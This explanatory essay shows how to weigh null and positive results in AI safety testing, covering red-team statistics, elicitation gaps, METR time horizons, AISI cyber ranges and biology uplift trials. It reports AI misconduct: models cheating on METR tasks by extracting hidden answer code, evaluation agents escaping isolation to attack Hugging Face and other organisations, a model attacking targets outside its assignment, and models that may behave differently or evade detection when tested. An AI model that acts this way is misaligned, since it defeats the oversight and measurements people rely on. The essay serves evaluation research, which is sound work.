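IARC has two categories for human evidence that doesn't point to a hazard. "Inadequate evidence" covers agents with no human studies, only poor ones, or good ones whose results conflict or are inconclusive. "Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" requires several high-quality studies that agree with one another and cover the full range of exposures people encounter.

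IARC also requires narrow confidence intervals with an upper limit below or close to 1, and no consistent tendency for risk to rise with exposure in either the individual studies or the pooled data. Because some cancers take more than 20 years to appear, studies with much less than about 30 years between exposure and diagnosis can't provide evidence of a lack of carcinogenicity. The results for people who had used mobile phones for more than 15 years would fail that condition even with much narrower intervals.

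Even when the evidence meets these conditions, the conclusion applies only to the cancers, populations, exposures and length of follow-up in the studies. IARC adds that nobody can ever exclude a very small risk.

Coffee shows how hard this is to achieve. In 2016, an IARC working group considered more than 1,000 studies in people and animals, according to the Union for International Cancer Control's *IARC Monographs evaluate drinking coffee, maté and very hot beverages*. IARC's *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018) records evidence suggesting that coffee does not cause cancers of the pancreas, liver, breast, womb lining or prostate. Coffee drinkers even had lower rates of liver and womb cancer. But the group examined more than 20 cancer sites, and IARC judged the human evidence inadequate for the rest. It therefore placed coffee in Group 3, "not classifiable", along with many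 substances that researchers have barely studied.

IARC used to have a Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Smith and Perfetti (2019, *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately into Group 4*) counted 499 agents in Group 3 and only one in Group 4, caprolactam, an ingredient of nylon. According to the chemical-safety database IPCS INCHEM, IARC had no epidemiological data on caprolactam and relied on animal studies. IARC therefore placed the only agent ever to enter its most reassuring category there without any null studies in people.

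In 2019 IARC merged Group 4 into Group 3. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) explain in *The IARC Monographs* that using human studies to rule out any cancer hazard would require adequate data on every susceptible population, exposure and type of cancer, which is "nearly impossible to attain". By July 2026, IARC's online database listed 498 of its 1,060 agents in Group 3.

IARC rarely reaches reassuring verdicts, partly because it chooses to review agents that people encounter and that have already shown some sign of causing cancer. Smith and Perfetti argue, from a random sample, that about a quarter of the chemicals in Group 3 belong in Group 4. If they are right, IARC's standard guards against false reassurance but also hides useful null results. Working groups can add a sentence saying that an agent is well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity. Where they haven't, readers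 need to check the evidence for each type of cancer, because coffee and a chemical that nobody has tested can have the same group number.

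## Read AI test results that show a capability or no failures

A safety report may state that an AI model produced no harmful outputs. Like IARC's Group 3, that statement could follow months of testing or very little. The earlier checks help an evaluator tell these cases apart, although none applies fully to AI.

| Earlier check | Equivalent for an AI model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
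| Could the instrument detect it? | Elicitation: the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what the model can do | Testers can't measure a detection limit as a laboratory can, and someone may find a better method after release |
| Did it reach anyone? | Someone has access to the model, intends harm and can overcome the remaining obstacles | People search for ways round obstacles, whereas a solvent doesn't search for a well |
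| Was the study large enough? | The number of prompts, or of separate test campaigns | Many prompts may be near copies, and attackers don't choose their requests at random |
| Could the design have shown harm? | A reference model known to have the capability serves as the positive control | The tested model's abilities may be harder to bring out than the reference model's |

Unlike a chemical, an AI system changes with each release and may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it.

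Attackers can also retry. If a forbidden request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that would be tolerable for accidental harm may therefore be too high when an attacker can keep trying.

### When testers get less out of a model than users could

A model that fails a test may lack the capability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. Readers of published research often can't tell which. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many test scores. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7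 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

That figure relies partly on estimated test dates. Among the 746 scored papers that stated when the tests took place, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than average, so the smaller figure may not apply to the rest.

A more basic problem is that many papers don't report the model settings they used. Some models can reason at length before they answer, and testers can often switch this mode on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models reported which setting they used. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

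Small losses in a test set-up can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of the set-up, such as tools and prompts. If each brings out 95% of what it could, and the losses are independent, the test reveals 63% of the model's full capability. At 90% each, it reveals 39%. They acknowledge that independence is a simplification and that they don't know whether any particular result would change with a newer model or better settings. Their audit shows how often readers can't judge the elicitation, but it doesn't show how many null results are wrong.

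### No harmful output in 520 prompts

In a red-team test, testers try to make a model misbehave. Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at a security company's laboratory, and such companies may have an interest in more demanding tests. Most of the calculations are simple enough to check, and the main ones are correct.

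One of Kaur's examples is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model produces no harmful output for any of them, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful outputs. Software that reports two-sided intervals would give 0.71%.

A failure rate well below that bound could still matter. If the model produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts on average, a test of 520 prompts would have a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of finding no failures, but a million similar requests would lead to about 1,000 harmful outputs.

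| True rate of harmful output | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 items and is a multiple-choice test of knowledge rather than a set of attacks. These test sets can rule out common failures but not rare, catastrophic ones.

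Kaur also calculates likelihood ratios, comparing each harm rate with half that rate because developers often claim to have halved a risk. For 1 in 100 against 1 in 200, a clean result on 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.07, so an evaluator who had given the higher rate a 20% probability should lower it to about 2%. For 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 16%. The ratio also depends on the alternative chosen, and is 0.59 when the rate of 1 in 1,000 is compared with a model that never produces the harm.

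Kaur argues that below a certain harm rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and look for other kinds of evidence. A clean result on 100,000 independent prompts would not halve the odds that a system has a given harm rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. The 100,000 limit is an assumption. Automated testers can send more prompts, but making them independent of one another is harder.

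Kaur's preprint states that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. The arithmetic is right, but both results favour the lower of the two harm rates being compared. Testers would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts at a rate of 1% and two or three at half that rate, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate. A single harmful output favours the higher rate, but is weaker evidence than a clean result, only when the higher rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

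A single reproduced failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output. Even after 520 clean responses, a different request might still elicit it.

### Near copies and repeated samples

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group.

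Suppose the 520 prompts come from 20 templates, with 26 versions of each. If all the versions of a template always gave the same result (ρ = 1), the test would amount to 20 trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 14%. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.5, so the 520 prompts count as about 149 independent ones and the bound is about 2%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which includes the correlation directly. For the invented test, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, about twice the original.

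Kaur finds a related ambiguity in Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with a confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20. A decision to release the model should depend on the rate per response, because users receive responses.

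### Test campaigns and reference models

Skilled testers often adapt each prompt to the model's last reply. A tester who sends 100 prompts this way has run one trial, much as a researcher who takes 100 blood samples from one rat has studied one rat. For a second trial, the team has to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

A single campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11. A fixed set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

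If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of only 0.67. Five failures of this kind together provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the better kind. A caption in the preprint gives the difference as two orders of magnitude, which contradicts the table below it. Still, a high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack a good test.

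To estimate the 90%, testers need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test procedure succeeds against them. A few attempts aren't enough for a precise estimate. If a team succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against the reference model, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, a failed campaign against the new model would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.11.

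The reference model also has to resemble the model under test. If the new model underperforms when it infers that it is being tested and the reference model doesn't, the control will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. The oestrogen control in CLARITY-BPA had a similar weakness.

### Prompts that resemble real requests

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the harm rate for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

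That is unsurprising because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful content. Kaur accepts that the comparison covers only ordinary use and does not show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Testing that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

Familiar prompts can also make a model look safer than it is. A model may have learned to refuse a request in one wording but not in another wording or language. Testers can check for this by rewording the prompts and by withholding some types of attack from the developer. If the failure rate rises sharply on the new prompts, the clean result on the old ones is weak evidence that the model will withstand attackers who write their own.

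### A simulated attack on a company network

A test can also reveal a dangerous capability without showing that anyone has come to harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

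Three successes show that the model can complete this attack. How reliably it does so is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65%.

The test left out most of the pathway to harm. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, so the test couldn't show whether someone with bad intentions would get that far. The range also had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

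The same evaluation included an uninformative null result. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show how well the model could attack industrial equipment. In a safety study, that ability would be classed as "not tested".

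Elicitation also affects these scores. In March, AISI researchers reported that raising models' computation budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with the smaller budget might therefore succeed with a larger one.

### What the real intrusions added

From July 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents, models that can take actions on a computer, had broken into real organisations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the year's hacking incidents as the background to the Anthropic chief executive's call for slower AI development.

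In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

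These cases confirm that AI agents can break into some real systems, which the simulation could not show. They also show that this can happen when nobody intends an attack, a risk that assessors who focus on malicious users would miss. The agents reached these organisations from the developers' own tests, so controls on who may use a model would not have stopped them.

The intrusions don't confirm that the simulation predicts real success rates. To calculate such a rate, an evaluator would need to know how many real systems the agents tried to enter and how many they breached. The cases also don't show that the agents could breach a well-defended target, or that a member of the public could repeat the intrusions with a released model. The developers supplied the computing power and the test conditions, and ordinary users may face safeguards that the agents did not. A breach establishes unauthorised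 access, but not how much damage followed.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without anyone asking it to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. Testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse for Astra, so its rate does not apply directly to the version that customers use. The test still supports the lesson of the intrusions, that an attack can begin without a person who wants one.

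The Anthropic cases also show that a clean incident record can be weak evidence that no incidents occurred. The evaluations dated back to April, so for about three months an assessor could have reported no known intrusions by the company's models. That null result would have come from monitoring that had not detected the intrusions.

### Three values for one model

METR measures a model's software skill by its time horizon. It gives the model many tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the length of task the model would complete half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the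 expected answer.

The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

When a model cheats on a task, METR doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure is like replacing a non-detect with zero and may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

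METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest is about the same as the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate understates the uncertainty because it assumes the standard rule for handling cheating is right, and changing that rule moves the estimate far outside the interval.

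METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable as a provisional judgement, but the trend is a prior and can't show that this model is typical, and the other scores came from the company whose product was under review.

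OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the cheating, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. The Hugging Face attack the following month weakened that argument, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

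METR had warned that a large fall in detected cheating among later models could mean that they are safer or that they have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that outside testers can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Like cheating, a shortage of tasks that a model can't do makes it hard for METR to find the model's upper limit. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

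An earlier result was easier to use. METR had estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end was still under six hours, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The upper end matters most to an evaluator worried about a dangerous capability, and it is the first end that a test can no longer estimate well as models improve.

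The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

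The human times are uncertain too. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 11.3 hours could then be anything from about 5 to 26 hours, even before accounting for the cheating. The estimated doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally does not change the estimated rate of progress, but it can still put a model on the wrong side of a fixed danger threshold.

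METR has since extended its tests. It published its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. That is another result with no successes, and its weight depends on how many designs the models produced and how well METR elicited them.

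Performance at work may also differ from performance on a test. *Research acceleration* estimates that by October, OpenAI's agents succeeded in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of software.

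In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a time horizon will hold for office work, but OpenAI's estimates and METR's tests involve different tasks and definitions of success. It is also less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose tasks where success is easy to check and keep trying until one attempt works.

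## Read trials of whether AI helps people do harm

A model that can answer dangerous questions may not much help someone who doesn't know what to ask, can't spot a wrong answer or lacks the practical skill to act on a right one. Researchers run uplift trials to find out how much people gain from an AI system. Some participants get the system and others attempt the same tasks without it. Uplift is the difference in success between the two groups.

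The first well-known trials tested whether AI helps people plan attacks. In January 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer written questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. That year, the research organisation RAND had small teams write attack plans, and those with an AI model did not produce significantly more viable plans. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, and a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out.

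### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published the results in February 2026. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before assignment. They worked without guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

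The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biological requests. The other group's devices blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Neither group could email anyone for advice or post questions on forums.

After a warm-up task in measuring liquids, participants could try to grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials but did not explain how to do the work.

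Participants knew which group they were in because chatbot access can't be disguised, but the scientists who assessed the samples and the analysts did not. Two couriers collected the samples and combined both groups' samples into one set before assessment. The pass marks were laboratory measurements that left little room for opinion. The team registered its main outcome before the trial and its detailed analysis plan before the groups were revealed. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, but still before the groups were revealed.

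The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Industry funding is a reason to check the design, as it is with drug studies. In this trial, the registration and blinding would have made it hard to influence the result.

### Planned results and later ones

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the table, "post hoc" means the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

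| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio and 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Planned, primary |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Planned, secondary |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Planned, secondary |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Planned, secondary |
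| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | Planned, secondary |
| A typical task, from a model of all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |
| All three core tasks, from the same model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | Post hoc |

All of these intervals include both no effect and a 50% gain. According to the abstract, AI "did not substantially increase" completion, but that conclusion is fair only if a 2.5-fold increase would not count as substantial.

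The last two rows come from a statistical model that combines results across tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. Their ranges are credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The ranges for the primary result and for a typical task have the same upper end, 2.62, by coincidence, but the typical-task range does not set an upper limit on the gain for the whole sequence.

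The result for growing cells became significant (80% against 62.5%, p = 0.025) in a planned analysis of only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But leaving out the dropouts weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias, and the team did not correct for testing several outcomes.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. The choice of steps also mattered. For virus production, the team had registered an intermediate milestone in advance, and the AI group did no better on it (13.0% against 13.2%). In the list of 22 steps, the team replaced that milestone with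 an easier one.

### Why the trial had so little power

The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference.

The team's predictions were furthest off for assembling DNA. The team expected success rates of 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner, but the models' suggestions for which materials to use were often wrong. For growing cells, the team expected AI to add 5 percentage points to the success rate, and it seemed to add 14.

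After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a success rate of 6.6% to 12.3%. The calculation is legitimate because the effect sizes did not come from the trial's result.

The 36% figure may still be too high. It applies to the large-sample test in the original registration, but the team later switched to an exact test, which is more conservative and better suited to small counts. At the same baseline, the exact test has only about 23% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. By the sample-size formula used earlier for rare illnesses, a new trial would need about 400 people per group for 80% power.

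### How far the result should lower belief in a doubling

The non-significant result alone gives a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or 0.67, for an odds ratio of 2 against no effect. With the exact test's 23% power and its actual false-positive rate of about 2%, the ratio is 0.78.

The counts say more. To use them, an evaluator needs success rates for each hypothesis, and nobody knows the true baseline. One solution is to choose the baseline that best fits both groups. If AI has no effect, that is 9 successes in 153 people, or 5.9%. If AI doubles the odds, the best fit is 4.0% without AI and 7.7% with it. The likelihood ratio is then:

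(0.040⁵ × 0.960⁷¹ × 0.077⁴ × 0.923⁷³) ÷ (0.059⁹ × 0.941¹⁴⁴) = 0.42

| Evidence used | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 20% | Belief after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 2, "not significant", 36% power | 0.67 | 14% | 40% |
| Odds ratio of 2, "not significant", exact test | 0.78 | 16% | 44% |
| Odds ratio of 2, from the counts | 0.42 | 10% | 30% |
| Odds ratio of 3, from the counts | 0.16 | 4% | 14% |

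The AI group did slightly worse. If AI doubles the odds, that result is less likely than one that narrowly missed significance, which would also have been reported as "not significant". The counts therefore lower belief in a doubling further than the phrase "not significant" does alone.

Fitting the baseline also matters, because five successes are too few to estimate the success rate without AI precisely. An evaluator who treated that rate as known to be 6.6% would get a ratio of 0.12. But if AI really doubles the odds of success, the true rate without AI is probably a little lower than 6.6%.

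A ratio of 0.42 is modest evidence that AI did not double novices' odds of finishing the full sequence. For growing cells, the same calculation favours an odds ratio of 2 over no effect by about 4 to 1, so the trial makes it more likely that AI helped novices with that task.

### Large gains on a screen

A study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio seems to contradict the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computer exercises, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87).

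That figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large gain, and on a set of virology questions the novices with AI (28%) beat experts without it (22%).

The tasks explain the difference from the laboratory trial better than the models do, because both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A correct answer completes a task on a screen, but a novice in a laboratory must also keep cells alive and handle small volumes accurately. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to hold the equipment.

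The study has its own weaknesses. The same ten people answered most of the question sets, alternating between using AI and not using it, so their answers are not independent. Another 47 people typically did one longer exercise each. A few participants found some of the questions posted online.

On one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, the novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made little difference because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. That would make sense if AI mainly helps people find information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

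The paper's abstract says that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting past safeguards, but the main text says only that they gave no indication of difficulty. Someone who met a refusal and didn't write about it would be counted in that 89.6%, so the figure doesn't show how many participants had little difficulty.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a smaller laboratory study before Active Site's results appeared (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). They asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

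Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The odds ratio is 6, but an exact test gives a p value of 0.52. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three for the other group, but it describes one success and then one more, which makes two.

The first-attempt counts favour an odds ratio of 2 over no effect by 1.7 to 1. Multiplying this ratio by the 0.42 from the larger trial gives 0.73, which is little evidence either way, but doing so treats two different tasks as one. Staff at Los Alamos also helped people who got stuck, which could have raised or lowered the difference between the groups.

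Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the samples will be small. They recommend detailed records of where people fail and how they use the AI. Such records are useful for finding problems, such as when an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. But variation between people is a reason to report wide uncertainty intervals rather than omit them, and without numbers nobody can combine results across studies.

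They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since an easy task leaves no room for improvement. The larger trial met that condition but still had little power, because hardly anyone completed the tasks with AI either. The tasks must also be ones that people could complete with the suspected amount of help, and only a sizeable pilot can show which tasks those are.

### Is the null result reassuring?

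The case for reassurance depends on what experts had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
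| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR that the result is very informative, partly because it surprised so many people.

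The surprising result shows that the forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't make the trial more precise. The forecasters also overestimated how well the internet group would do, and the low success rate in both groups weakened the trial. The trial still contradicts the forecasts of a large gain from AI. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 15-point gap between the two median forecasts. A small cut in estimated risk is reasonable.

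Sceptics can reply that nine successes in 153 people are too few to learn much from. Active Site itself points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

How much this matters depends on the smallest harm of concern, which the team did not set. If assessors had decided in advance to act on a gain of 10 percentage points, the result would exclude that gain, but it would be inconclusive if their threshold were a doubling of the success rate. A doubling from 6.6% is a gain of less than 7 points, yet among 1,000 determined novices it would mean 66 more successes. The trial also provided a baseline that experts had disagreed about, which will make later trials easier to design and interpret.

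The trial may also have understated what AI could do for a more skilled user. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have commented on a photograph of their cells. Hong and colleagues argue against a simple link between use and success because people who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells. But the estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the result is inconclusive and compatible with a strong link.

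Some conditions made the tasks easier than a real attempt. The researchers provided a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and removed the models' safety filters. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. These differences affect how often anyone would succeed, and it is hard to say whether they would raise or lower the gain from AI.

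### Experts may gain more than novices

An expert can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, so an improvement in AI may help experts before it helps novices. If so, assessors who wait until AI helps novices will get their warning late. Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher.

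There is little direct evidence on whether experts gain more from AI than students do. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, says only that the size of the gain may depend on what users already know. Experts could also gain less on tasks they can already do.

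The best argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths. A country of 300 million people would have an expected 300 such people, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 biologists with doctorates. This estimate holds only if training and intent are unrelated, and it leaves out the greater damage an expert might do. Both groups need trials, and people with some training who lack one particular skill may matter most.

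Trials of experts are harder to run because experts' experience varies widely, from recent graduates to professors with 20 years in the field. Researchers could have each expert do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that expert's two results. No one appears to have published a trial of this kind conducted in a laboratory.

### Trials with 2026 models

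The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and much better ones have replaced them. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The closest evidence is again from written work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its 2026 safety report, describes an exercise in which biologists with doctorates designed protocols. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable.

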